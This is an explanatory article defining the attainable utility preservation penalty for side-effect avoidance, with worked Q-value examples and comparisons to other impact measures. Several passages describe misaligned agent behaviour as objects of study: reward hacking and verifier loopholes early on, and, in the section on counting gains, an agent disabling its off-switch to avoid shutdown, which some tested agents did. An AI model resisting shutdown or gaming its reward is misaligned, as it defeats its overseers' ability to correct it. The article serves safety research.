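# The Attainable Utility Preservation Penalty: Its Formal Definition

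## Background: misspecified rewards, side effects and Q-values

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for training an agent to carry out a task without damaging things unrelated to the task. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) receives a number (the reward) after each action and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. AUP subtracts a penalty from the reward that the designers wrote. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the standard definition of the penalty, which requires only a little textbook theory, chiefly a quantity called the Q-value.

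### What a reward leaves out

Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe the reward as the designer's way of communicating what the agent should achieve, not how. The agent's objective depends only on this number, so anything the designer cares about but did not put into the reward doesn't count.

Suppose a factory robot earns 1 for reaching a loading bay and 0 otherwise. A crate stands on the direct route. Going around it takes two extra steps, while going straight pushes the crate into a corner, where the robot can never get it out. The reward has no term for the crate, so the score depends on the extra steps but not on what happens to the crate. Turner and colleagues ran a version of this in a grid world, a toy environment made of squares, and an ordinary reinforcement learner went straight for its goal and wedged the crate in the corner.

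Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so an agent optimising it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage on the task. The designer can add a penalty for a particular side effect, but there are too many possible side effects to penalise one by one. In their example, a robot knocks over a vase while carrying a box across a room, and a penalty for knocking over the vase does nothing to protect the electrical socket or the walls.

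A reward function is *misspecified* when it misstates or omits part of what the designers want. A *side effect* is a change the agent causes that the task does not require and the designers would not want. Side effects differ from reward hacking, in which the agent finds a shortcut to earning reward on the task itself. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that switches off its vision so that it finds no mess.

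*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a real case in which a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. The paper notes that side effects can occur even when the objective matches the user's goals, because the machine's model of its surroundings is incomplete. For example, a vacuum cleaner that cannot detect the mess will spread it under any reward.

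A purer example of indifference comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which language-model agents operate simulated everyday apps and automated tests grade the outcome. In one task, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who still owe their share of a work dinner. The correct run sends three requests. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) repeated the last request, making four, and the tests passed both runs. Three published training methods compute their rewards from these tests, so a run that bills one coworker twice would earn full reward, and training would neither discourage nor encourage the duplicate.

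WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser, had a similar gap. Its form checker, when called once after submission, passed all 36 edited runs that filled in a field nobody had asked for. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the checkers' source code, so these counts show that the gaps exist but don't measure how often agents make such errors. The AppWorld gap was also easy to close once somebody had thought of duplicates. One added count check for each affected type of task rejected every duplicate and still passed every correct run.

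### Correcting the reward, round after round

Designers who cannot specify the whole reward at the first attempt can revise it later. Turner and colleagues base their case for AUP on this, and describe reward design as a repeated game. The designers supply a reward function, and the agent finds and carries out the behaviour that scores best on it. The designers see what went wrong and correct the reward, the agent optimises the corrected version, and the cycle repeats.

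The important quantity in this game is the total, over all the rounds, of the reward that the designers should have written. The shortfall is usually called *regret*. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines regret as the expected reward of the best possible behaviour minus the expected reward of the agent's own behaviour.

Some mistakes then lose much more reward than others. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place wastes one round. A robot that breaks an expensive machine spoils that round and every later one in which the correct reward depends on the machine. If the game lasts ten rounds and each is worth 1, going to the wrong place in the first round loses 1, while breaking the machine in that round can lose all 10. Turner and colleagues write that after such a mistake "correction is futile". Likewise, designers who find the crate shoved onto open floor can rewrite the reward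 so that the robot fetches it back, but this won't work if the crate is jammed in the corner, because the robot can no longer fetch it.

So the agent should keep its ability to do well on the correct reward, but the designers don't know that reward, or they would have used it. Turner and colleagues' answer rests on a hunch that goals overlap. Spilled paint interferes with every objective that involves a clean floor, and a broken machine rules out every product it could have made. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary objectives will therefore often stay able to pursue the correct one, even though its designers never identified it. This claim depends on how goals are related in the environments people care about, so it needs experimental support.

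*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a mathematical version of the repeated game, which began as an analogy. The agent starts out uncertain about the true reward, and the human reveals it in full at some later time. The paper compares the agent to an Uber driver between fares, who does well to wait within easy reach of a range of likely customers. It proves that, until the human reveals the true reward, the best behaviour balances the reward the agent can expect now, averaged over the candidates, against its ability to do well later on whichever candidate proves to be the true one. This supports the motive for AUP, but the paper acknowledges that it does not derive the AUP formula as a solution to the game.

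### The Markov decision process

"Ability to pursue a goal" has to become a number before an agent can lose reward over it. The standard tool is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, a model of the agent's world with five parts, written ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states. In the crate example, a state records which square the robot occupies and which square the crate occupies.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
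- T is the transition function. T(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R is the reward function. R(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which sets how much future rewards count.

"Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto advise thinking of this as a requirement on how the state is described. The state must include a record of any past event that still affects the future.

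In AUP, R is the *primary reward*, which the designers wrote for the task and may have misspecified. A *policy* π assigns to each state s the action π(s) that the agent takes there.

Discounting works by multiplication. A reward one step away counts for γ times its face value, a reward two steps away for γ² times, and so on, which makes the total for a run of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

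Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the total reward finite even if the run never ends, provided the rewards are bounded, and it favours getting things done sooner. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, the two extra steps being the robot's detour round the crate. The difference of 0.02 is small, but the reward has no term for the crate, so it is enough to make the robot take the shorter route.

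MIT's course notes *Markov Decision Processes* explain another way to read γ, as the probability that the process continues after each step. The agent's expected lifetime is then 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. An agent with a larger γ takes more of the future into account.

### Value and Q-value

The *value* of a state under a policy is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows that policy:

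V^π(s) = the expected value of r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …, starting from s and following π

Some policies do better than others. The *optimal value* is what the best of them achieves:

V(s) = the maximum of V^π(s) over all policies π

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, also call this quantity the *attainable utility* of the reward function at s, which gives the method its name. It measures how much reward the agent could collect if it pursued only that reward function from s onward, whether or not it ever does. For example, a robot whose job is to reach the loading bay still has an attainable utility for stacking crates.

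Optimal value also allows a sharper definition of a bad side effect. Turner and colleagues (2022) define a negative side effect as one that reduces the potential value for the true, unknown reward function. Under this definition, even a change that looks dramatic is harmless if everything the designers really want remains as attainable as before.

V belongs to a state, and a penalty on actions needs a number that belongs to an action. The *Q-value* of action a in state s is the expected discounted total from taking a now and acting as well as possible ever after:

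Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · Σ T(s,a,s′) · V(s′), summing over all next states s′

The optimal Q-value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of the value still attainable from the states the action may lead to. It assumes the agent acts optimally after that first action, so a foolish action can still have a high Q-value if the agent can easily undo it. The optimal value of a state is the Q-value of the best action there.

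Each reward function has its own V and Q. Besides the primary reward, AUP uses a set of *auxiliary* reward functions, R₁, R₂ and so on, which serve only to measure what the agent could still achieve. V_i and Q_i are the optimal value and Q-value for R_i.

A Q-value worked out by hand makes this less abstract. Let the crate begin on a painted mark, and let R₁ pay 1 for every step that ends with the crate on the mark and 0 for every other step. Set γ = 0.9, and suppose that every action has a certain result. If the robot leaves the crate alone now and for ever, it collects

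1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …

If x is this sum, the terms after the first add up to 0.9x, so x = 1 + 0.9x and x = 10.

Now suppose the robot shoves the crate aside onto open floor, where one more action can pull it back onto the mark. The shove earns 0. From the next step on, the robot can earn 1 per step forever. This is the same reward stream as before, delayed by one step, so the Q-value of the shove is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the robot instead shoves the crate into the corner, no later action can earn anything, so the Q-value of that shove is 0.

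For any γ, the stream is worth 1/(1 − γ) if it starts at once and γ/(1 − γ) if it starts a step late, so a one-step delay always lowers the value by exactly 1. Losing the stream permanently lowers the value by 1/(1 − γ), which grows as the agent looks further ahead. Turner and colleagues used γ = 0.996 by default in their 2019 experiments, which would make the values 250 and 249, with the corner still at 0.

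The *no-op*, written ∅, is the action of doing nothing for one step. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent can always take it. In their grid worlds, the agent can move up, down, left or right, or take the no-op. During a no-op, the rest of the world keeps changing, so a conveyor belt keeps running and a person walking past keeps walking. Q_i(s,∅) is how much of reward R_i the agent could collect by doing nothing for one step and then pursuing R_i as well as it can. For the crate on its mark, this is the 10 calculated above.

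At each step, AUP reduces the agent's reward in proportion to how much its action, compared with doing nothing, changes how well it could achieve a set of other goals. The designers supply these goals, which need not include the correct one.

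## The penalty: comparing Q-values after an action and after doing nothing

Let the designers supply a finite auxiliary set of N reward functions, R₁ to R_N. For an action a in state s, Turner and colleagues define the penalty as

PENALTY(s,a) = Σ |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|, summing over i = 1, …, N

and the AUP reward, on which the agent trains, as

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · PENALTY(s,a) / SCALE(s)

The designers choose λ, a non-negative weight on the penalty. SCALE(s) is a positive number that keeps the penalty's size from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

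### Reading the formula term by term

Both Q-values in a term assume that the agent pursues R_i optimally after the first step, so any difference between them comes from that step alone.

The formula takes the absolute value of the change in Q-value for each auxiliary reward before summing, so gains and losses both add to the penalty. If it summed first, a gain for one goal would cancel an equal loss for another, and an action that destroyed one ability while creating another could have a penalty of zero.

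The no-op always has a penalty of zero because the two Q-values being compared are the same. Any other action has a penalty of zero only if its Q-value equals the no-op's Q-value for every auxiliary reward function. The penalty does not include the primary reward.

PENALTY(s,a), like R(s,a), depends only on the present state and action. Replacing R with R_AUP therefore gives another MDP, ⟨S, A, T, R_AUP, γ⟩, which standard algorithms can solve. The agent adds up discounted AUP rewards, so it accounts for future penalties. For example, a robot may start on a longer route to avoid a push that would incur a large penalty ten steps later.

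### The crate example in full

The crate from the earlier example can be in three positions: M (middle), on its painted mark; R (right), on the open floor to the right; and C, in the corner. The model leaves out where the robot stands, so these positions are the only states. The action "right" moves the crate from M to R, "back" moves it from R to M, and "down" moves it from M to C. No action moves the crate out of C. In every state the robot can also take the no-op, which leaves the crate where it is. All actions are deterministic, and γ = 0.9.

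The auxiliary set contains three reward functions. R₁ pays 1 for each step that begins with the crate in M, R₂ pays 1 for each step that begins with it in R, and R₃ does so for C. Each of them depends on the state alone. (Paying at the end of each step instead, which gave the two shoves Q-values of 9 and 0, would divide every difference between Q-values by 0.9.)

The attainable utility V_i depends on how many moves the crate is from the position that R_i rewards. As before, V_i is 10 if the crate is already there and 9 if it is one move away. It is 8.1 if the crate is two moves away and 0 if the robot cannot get it there.

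| Crate in | V₁ (pays in M) | V₂ (pays in R) | V₃ (pays in C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| R | 9 | 10 | 8.1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The Q-value of an action is the reward for the present state plus 0.9 times the value of the state that follows. Take "right" from M. For R₁ the robot earns 1 now and moves to a state worth 9, which gives 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. For R₂ it earns nothing now and moves to a state worth 10, which gives 9, and for R₃ it gets 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. The same arithmetic for all the actions at M gives:

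| Action at M | Q₁ | Q₂ | Q₃ | PENALTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no-op | 10 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| right | 9.1 | 9 | 7.29 | 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.61 |
| down | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 + 8.1 + 0.9 = 18 |

The irrecoverable push has about seven times the penalty of the recoverable one. Its penalty is large because jamming the crate removes nearly all the reward the robot could have obtained from R₁ and R₂. Nobody specified that corners are bad, and one of the three auxiliary reward functions even gives reward for having the crate there.

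The value of M under R₂ is 9, but the Q-value of the no-op is only 8.1, because waiting delays the crate's arrival in R by one step. "Right" avoids that delay, so it counts as a gain of 0.9 for R₂. Because of small differences like this, nearly any movement has some penalty.

From R, "back" also has a penalty of 2.61. A robot that pushes the crate to the right and then pulls it back incurs that penalty twice, although the crate ends up where it began. From C, the robot can only leave the crate where it is, which has no penalty. It therefore incurs the penalty of 18 only once, when it causes the loss.

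Turner and colleagues introduce the method with a geometric picture in which each auxiliary reward has its own axis. With three rewards, the space has three dimensions, and each action at M is a point whose coordinates are its Q-values: the no-op is at (10, 8.1, 8.1), "right" at (9.1, 9, 7.29) and "down" at (1, 0, 9). Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, call such a list of Q-values an attainable-utility profile. The penalty is the L1, or taxicab, distance between an action's profile and the no-op's, which is the length of the shortest path between them that runs only parallel to the axes.

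The straight-line distances would be shorter, 1.51 for "right" and 12.1 for "down", and would rank some actions differently. Suppose one action lowers the Q-value for a single goal by 9, and another lowers the Q-values for three goals by 3 each. Both are 9 away from the no-op in L1 distance, but their straight-line distances are 9 and 5.2. L1 distance therefore gives a large loss on one goal the same weight as small losses on several goals that add up to the same total.

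### The penalty as a difference between next states

The crate's penalties can also come straight from the table of attainable utilities. Whenever an auxiliary reward depends only on the state, its Q-value is

Q_i(s,a) = R_i(s) + γ · Σ T(s,a,s′) · V_i(s′), summing over all next states s′

The no-op has the same formula with ∅ in place of a. Subtracting one from the other removes R_i(s), since the agent earns it for being in s, whatever it does there. What remains is

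PENALTY(s,a) = γ · Σ |E[V_i(s′) after a] − E[V_i(s′) after ∅]|, summing over i

where E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by the transition probabilities. For "right", the values of R and M differ by 1, 1 and 0.9, and 0.9 × 2.9 = 2.61. For "down", the values of C and M differ by 10, 9 and 1, and 0.9 × 20 = 18.

The penalty therefore compares two possible next states by what the robot could still do from each, and the action that leads there has no separate effect. The action does matter if an auxiliary reward depends on it directly, which the 2019 definition allows. For example, if some R_i gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot sounds its horn, sounding the horn has a penalty of 1 every time, even if the sound has no lasting effect. The random auxiliary rewards in the 2019 experiments depended only on the state, and the 2020 paper by Turner and colleagues restricts the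 definition to such rewards.

When outcomes are random, the penalty averages over them before comparing an action with the no-op, because the expectation lies inside the absolute value. Suppose that, for some auxiliary reward, the no-op leads to a state worth 5, while another action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. The action's average is also 5, so it adds nothing to the penalty for this auxiliary reward.

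This can hide a real risk, even with several auxiliary rewards. Give the robot at R a second way to bring the crate back, a hard yank that lands it in M nine times out of ten and in the corner the tenth time. The yank is also a slightly quicker route to the corner, so V₃(R) rises from 8.1 to 0.9 × (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 10) = 8.19. Compared with leaving the crate in R, the two ways back change the expected next-state values as follows:

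| Action at R | Change in V₁ | Change in V₂ | Change in V₃ | PENALTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful pull | +1 | −1 | +0.81 | 0.9 × 2.81 = 2.53 |
| hard yank | 0 | −1.9 | +0.91 | 0.9 × 2.81 = 2.53 |

The penalties are identical. A one-in-ten chance of losing the crate for good in the corner doesn't change the total, because the risk cancels a gain for R₁ that would otherwise have counted towards the penalty. If that chance rises above one in ten, R₁ has a net loss and the penalty increases.

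Taking the absolute value for each outcome and then averaging would give the yank a penalty of 4.15 and leave the careful pull at 2.53. But this order can also penalise the robot for randomness it doesn't affect. Suppose a forklift randomly moves the crate or leaves it alone, whatever the robot does. If the calculation sampled outcomes for the action and the no-op separately, they would often differ because of the forklift, and the robot would be penalised. Averaging first removes randomness that is the same for the action and the no-op.

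### Why reversible actions have small penalties

The gap between 2.61 and 18 follows from a general result. The 2020 paper by Turner and colleagues bounds how far attainable utility can differ between two states when the agent can travel in both directions. Let the auxiliary reward lie between 0 and 1 in every state. If the agent can get from s to s′ for certain in k₁ steps, and from s′ to s for certain in k₂ steps, then

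|V_i(s) − V_i(s′)| ≤ (1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ), where k is the larger of k₁ and k₂

The proof needs only one idea, which is that an agent in s always has the option of going to s′ first. On the way it collects at least 0, because no reward is negative. Once there, it can act as well as possible for R_i, and it then collects V_i(s′), discounted by the k₁ steps of the journey. The best behaviour from s does at least as well as this plan, so

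V_i(s) ≥ γ^k₁ · V_i(s′)

Rearranging gives V_i(s′) − V_i(s) ≤ (1 − γ^k₁) · V_i(s′). No value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of a reward of 1 at every step, so V_i(s′) exceeds V_i(s) by at most (1 − γ^k₁)/(1 − γ). The same argument for the return journey shows that V_i(s) exceeds V_i(s′) by at most (1 − γ^k₂)/(1 − γ). The longer journey gives the looser bound, which therefore holds in both directions.

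The bound equals 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(k−1), which is at most k because it has k terms, none larger than 1. So if the agent can get from either state to the other within k steps, moving between them changes the value it can attain for any goal by at most k steps of maximum reward.

M and R are one step apart in each direction, so the bound is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The actual differences are 1, 1 and 0.9, so the bound cannot be any tighter. The bound also limits the penalty of "right" to at most 0.9 × 3 × 1 = 2.7, close to the actual 2.61. The bound does not apply to M and C, because the agent cannot return from C to M. There, the value for R₁ falls by 10, the largest fall possible at this discount factor.

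The discount factor controls how far apart the two pushes lie. For any γ, the penalty of "right" from M works out as γ(2 + γ) and that of "down" as 2γ/(1 − γ):

| γ | right | down | down ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 18 | 6.9 |
| 0.996 | 2.98 | 498 | 167 |

An agent with a low discount factor γ hardly distinguishes a delay from a permanent loss. Turner and colleagues saw this in their 2019 grid worlds, where a low γ substantially penalized movement itself because the auxiliary Q-values depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings. In the level with the crate, performance was best at a γ of about 0.996. It declined as γ came closer to 1 because the Q-values then took more experience to learn.

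Slow repairs are an intermediate case. If undoing a change takes 30 steps, the bound at γ = 0.9 is 9.6, close to the maximum of 10 for a permanent change. At γ = 0.996 it is about 28, and the maximum is 250. Whether a repairable change counts as minor under the penalty therefore depends on how long the repair takes relative to how far ahead the agent looks.

The result gives an upper bound on the penalty for reversible actions but no lower bound for irreversible ones. An irreversible action has no penalty if none of the auxiliary rewards depends on what it destroys.

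The same inequality holds for the correct reward, whatever it is, as long as it also lies between 0 and 1. An agent that could always return to its starting state within k steps would never lower the attainable utility of the correct reward more than k below its initial level. The 2020 paper notes that simply requiring the agent to keep its starting state within reach is often impossible, because many environments change irreversibly anyway.

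### Why gains count as well as losses

The penalty counts gains in an agent's ability to achieve other goals as well as losses, even though designers should be pleased when an action makes the correct reward easier to achieve. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early post on the method, argues that both are kinds of impact. Losses occur when an agent commits resources to its own goal, because those resources are no longer available for other goals. An agent that becomes better able to achieve a wide range of goals gains power. Developing powerful optimisation algorithms that would help with almost anything changes most other abilities far more than narrowly improving an algorithm for the task at hand.

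The absolute value ensures that neither kind of impact goes unpenalised when it affects many goals at once. The sum of the absolute changes is always at least as large as the absolute value of their sum. For "down", the signed changes are −9, −8.1 and +0.9, which add up to −16.2, so the penalty must be at least 16.2. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents AUP while asking whether people can build capable agents that have limited impact and do not seek power. If power means the average value an agent can attain across the auxiliary goals, the bound implies that an action that greatly raises or lowers the agent's power must have a large penalty.

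In the crate example, though, counting gains makes little difference. Without them the penalties would be 1.71 and 17.1 instead of 2.61 and 18. As half of the reversibility proof shows, if the agent can move from s to s′ in one step, then V_i(s) is at least γ · V_i(s′), because moving there is one of its options. So V_i(s′) can exceed V_i(s) by at most 1. If the world doesn't change during a no-op, a single action can therefore raise an auxiliary Q-value by at most γ, but can lower one by as much as γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 these limits are 0.9 and 9. In such a world an agent can still become much more capable over many steps, but each step adds only a small penalty for this.

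An action produces a large gain in one step when doing nothing would lose an opportunity, and the case that worried Turner and colleagues was shutdown. Suppose the designers notice a mistake in the reward and are about to switch the robot off. Suppose also that an auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step that begins with the robot running. If the robot takes the no-op, it earns 1 for the present step and nothing afterward, so Q(s,∅) = 1. If it disables the off-switch, it can earn 1 per step forever, so the Q-value is 10. Disabling the switch therefore raises the Q-value by 9. A penalty on decreases alone would be zero, so it wouldn't discourage the robot from preventing its own correction. With the absolute value, the penalty is 9. Other auxiliary rewards behave much the same, since a robot that is off can't pursue any of them.

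The absolute value also penalizes actions that lower the Q-value. When nobody plans to switch the robot off, waiting has a Q-value of 10 and shutting itself down has a Q-value of 1, so the penalty for shutting itself down is again 9. Turner and colleagues want the agent to accept shutdown without having a reason to bring it about.

The argument was tested in a small grid world where the agent is shut down unless it reaches and disables an off-switch within two steps. The version of AUP that penalised only decreases disabled the switch, and the version that used the absolute value did not. The second version compared simulated runs of several no-ops, because a comparison over a single step gives too small a penalty when shutdown is still two steps away.

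DeepMind researchers ran a separate implementation of this test, described in *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*. Their agents disabled the switch when penalised only for decreases in attainable utility, but not when penalised for absolute changes. The results were the same when the researchers replaced attainable utility with relative reachability, a measure of how easily the agent can get to other states. In their remaining environments, the choice between decreases and absolute changes affected behaviour in only one case, which involved a different baseline. In that case the agent took a vase off a conveyor belt that would otherwise have destroyed it, so doing nothing would again have led to a loss.

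According to the same DeepMind post, counting gains can hinder an agent from making desirable changes. Pulling a vase off the belt or stopping a fire preserves many abilities that the agent would have lost by waiting, and AUP penalises it for each of them. The formula cannot distinguish a rescue from an escape. To get the agent to intervene, the designers have to make the primary reward large enough to outweigh the penalty.

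### Learning all the Q-values at once

The crate's Q-values took a few lines of arithmetic because the robot's world had three states and known rules. An agent that doesn't know the rules has to estimate them from experience. The usual method for small environments is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table with one entry for each state and action and corrects an entry every time it takes that action in that state. Turner and colleagues use one table for each auxiliary reward and another for the AUP reward. After each step from s to s′ by action a, the agent updates every table with the same rule:

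target = R_i(s,a) + γ · (the largest Q_i(s′,a′) over all actions a′)

Q_i(s,a) ← Q_i(s,a) + α · (target − Q_i(s,a))

The target is a new estimate of the Q-value, calculated from the reward just received and the table's current estimate of the next state's value. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the target. At α = 1, the default in the 2019 experiments, the target replaces the old entry.

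The agent can update all the tables from the same experience, because it can calculate each auxiliary reward for a step whatever its reason for taking that step. The update rule also uses the largest Q-value at s′ under R_i, whichever action the agent takes next, so each table approaches the optimal Q-values for its own reward. With the default of 30 auxiliary rewards, a single step updates 31 tables.

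Unlike the other tables, the table for the AUP reward is learned from a reward that contains the penalty, which the agent computes from auxiliary tables that are still changing. Suppose the robot begins with zeros everywhere and α = 1. It first takes the no-op in M, which sets Q₁(M,∅) to 1. In its next trial it jams the crate, which sets Q₁(M,down) to 1 as well. The entry for "down" is already correct, but the entry for the no-op is far too low. Because the two are equal, R₁ contributes nothing to the penalty for "down". A second no-op raises Q₁(M,∅) to 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and a third raises it to 2.71. After ten no-ops it is about 6.5, and R₁ contributes 5.5 to the penalty instead of the true 9. Early in training, then, the penalty does too little to deter the robot from jamming the crate, because the robot has not yet learned how much the crate's present position is worth.

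Although the AUP reward changes during learning, Turner and colleagues show that the AUP Q-values converge with probability 1. They assume finitely many states and actions, a γ below 1, and a SCALE that stays positive and converges. The agent must keep trying every action in every state while gradually coming to favor the actions with the highest estimated Q-values. The learning rates must shrink over time, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. A classic result shows that ordinary Q-learning converges for a fixed reward under these conditions, and it applies directly to the auxiliary tables.

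Because the auxiliary Q-values converge, the penalty does too. Each term of the penalty contains two Q-values, so if every auxiliary Q-value is within ε/(2N) of its limit, each term is off by at most ε/N and the whole penalty by at most ε. With three auxiliary rewards, for example, Q-values accurate to within 0.05 give a penalty accurate to within 0.3. Since SCALE approaches a positive limit, the penalty divided by SCALE also converges, and so does the AUP reward.

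Finally, a nearly correct reward gives nearly correct Q-values. If the reward is never off by more than δ, a discounted total of rewards is off by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the reward can shift a Q-value by at most 0.1. As the auxiliary tables converge, this error shrinks to zero, so Q-learning on the AUP reward approaches the values it would have reached with an exact penalty from the start.

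The proof works because the auxiliary Q-values used in the AUP reward don't depend on that reward. The penalty affects which states the agent visits, and so which Q-values it updates, but under the assumption of endless exploration, the agent keeps updating all of them.

The theorem does not strictly cover the 2019 experiments, because their learning rate stayed fixed at 1 instead of shrinking. This matters little in those grid worlds, where an action always has the same result, so there is no random noise for a smaller learning rate to average out. The 2020 paper's larger environments have billions of states, so Turner and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, to which the proof does not apply. They also trained the auxiliary Q-network first, for a million steps, and then froze it while the agent trained on the AUP reward, rather than learning everything at once. Freezing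 it kept changes in the auxiliary estimates from shifting the penalty.

Convergence also doesn't rule out damage during learning. An agent without a model of its world learns how pushing a crate into the corner affects its auxiliary Q-values by doing it. The 2020 paper acknowledges that AUP constrains the agent's final behaviour, and that the agent can still make serious mistakes while it learns.

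## How this differs from penalising changes in the state of the world

An older way to discourage side effects is to penalise the agent for making the world different. The designers describe each state s by a list of numbers f(s), its *features*, and choose a reference state. The agent then trains on

R(s,a) − β · ‖f(s′) − f(s_ref)‖

where s′ is the state after the action, s_ref is the reference state, the double bars stand for a distance, and β is a weight like AUP's λ. The features could be the positions of objects or the contents of every square in a grid. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) uses a state-change penalty of this type as a simple rival to its own method, with the observed starting state as the reference.

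Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had much more powerful machines in mind. They propose describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, so that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. If v is one full set of values for these variables, the penalty is

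the maximum over v of |P(v | AI turned on) − P(v | AI never turned on)|

This penalty compares probabilities, so it does not count accidents that nobody could foresee. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, whose vote then decides a very close election. The breakfast has a large effect, but nobody could have predicted which candidate it would help.

### The crate under a state-change penalty

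Suppose the features are the crate's coordinates, with M at (0,0), R at (1,0) and the corner C at (0,−1). "Right" moves the crate from M to R and "down" moves it from M to C, so each leads to a state at a distance of 1 from the state that a no-op would leave. Counting the grid squares whose contents change gives 2 for both, because one square is emptied and one is filled. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, with the crate's position as its only variable, gives 1 for both, because either push moves the crate to its new position with certainty. PENALTY, however, is 2.61 for "right" and 18 for "down".

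No choice of β fixes this, because a larger β raises the penalty for both pushes by the same amount. If the pushes are equally useful for the task, any β that stops the agent from pushing the crate into the corner also stops it from pushing the crate onto the open floor. The designers could add a feature that records whether the crate is stuck, but they would then be listing side effects one by one again.

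Armstrong and Levinstein also sketch a penalty that looks more like AUP. It is low when turning the AI on makes little expected difference to any of a large set of utility functions. Suppose the robot makes one push and then does nothing, and the result is scored by the three auxiliary rewards from the crate example. With no push, R₁ would total 10 and the others 0. After "right", R₁ totals 1 and R₂ totals 9. After "down", R₁ totals 1 and R₃ totals 9. The largest difference is 9 in both cases, so the two pushes again get the same penalty. The penalties differ only when the calculation uses how much of each reward the robot could still collect if it tried, because only then does it matter that the robot can pull the crate back from R.

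State-change penalties can also be large when very little is at stake. Suppose the robot has a button that turns all 400 warehouse floor tiles from grey to pink at once, without affecting how the crate moves. If the features include the colour of each tile, pressing the button has a state-change penalty of 400, compared with 1 for losing the crate in the corner. The AUP penalty for pressing it is zero, because the crate is in M whether the robot presses the button or does nothing, and the attainable utilities from M are 10, 9 and 9 on a floor of either colour.

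That zero depends on the auxiliary set. With an auxiliary reward for grey tiles, pressing the button would incur a penalty, though possibly a small one. If a second press restores the grey, the reversibility bound limits the penalty to 0.9 for each auxiliary reward between 0 and 1, however many tiles there are. If the pink is permanent, the limit is 9. The auxiliary set can also miss changes that people do care about. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that an agent's more distant effects may not show up in its auxiliary Q-values.

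AUP and state-change penalties both measure distance, but a state-change penalty compares facts about the world, while AUP compares how well the agent could achieve various goals in it.

### Relative reachability

Between the two lies a measure whose coordinates are prospects but whose list of goals comes straight from the list of states. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

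Reach(x,y) = the maximum over policies of E[γ^N], where N is the number of steps from x to y

It is 1 if the agent is already at y, 0.9 if y is one certain step away at γ = 0.9, and 0 if the agent can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline state b:

RR(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(Reach(b,y) − Reach(s,y), 0), summing over all states y

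Gains count as zero. For the crate, the reachabilities are:

| Crate in | Reach of M | Reach of R | Reach of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| R | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The baseline is M, where a no-op leaves the crate. "Right" moves the crate to open floor and lowers the reachability of M by 0.1 and of C by 0.09, so its penalty is 0.19/3, or about 0.063. "Down" moves the crate into the corner and lowers the reachability of M by 1 and of R by 0.9, so its penalty is 1.9/3, or about 0.633, which is ten times the penalty for "right".

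Every entry in this table is a tenth of the corresponding attainable utility. Each R_i gives a reward of 1 for every step with the crate in the right place, and the robot can leave the crate there forever, so V_i is the reachability multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). Under the decrease-only version of PENALTY, the corner is also ten times as bad. In this small world, the two measures differ only in scale and in how they treat gains.

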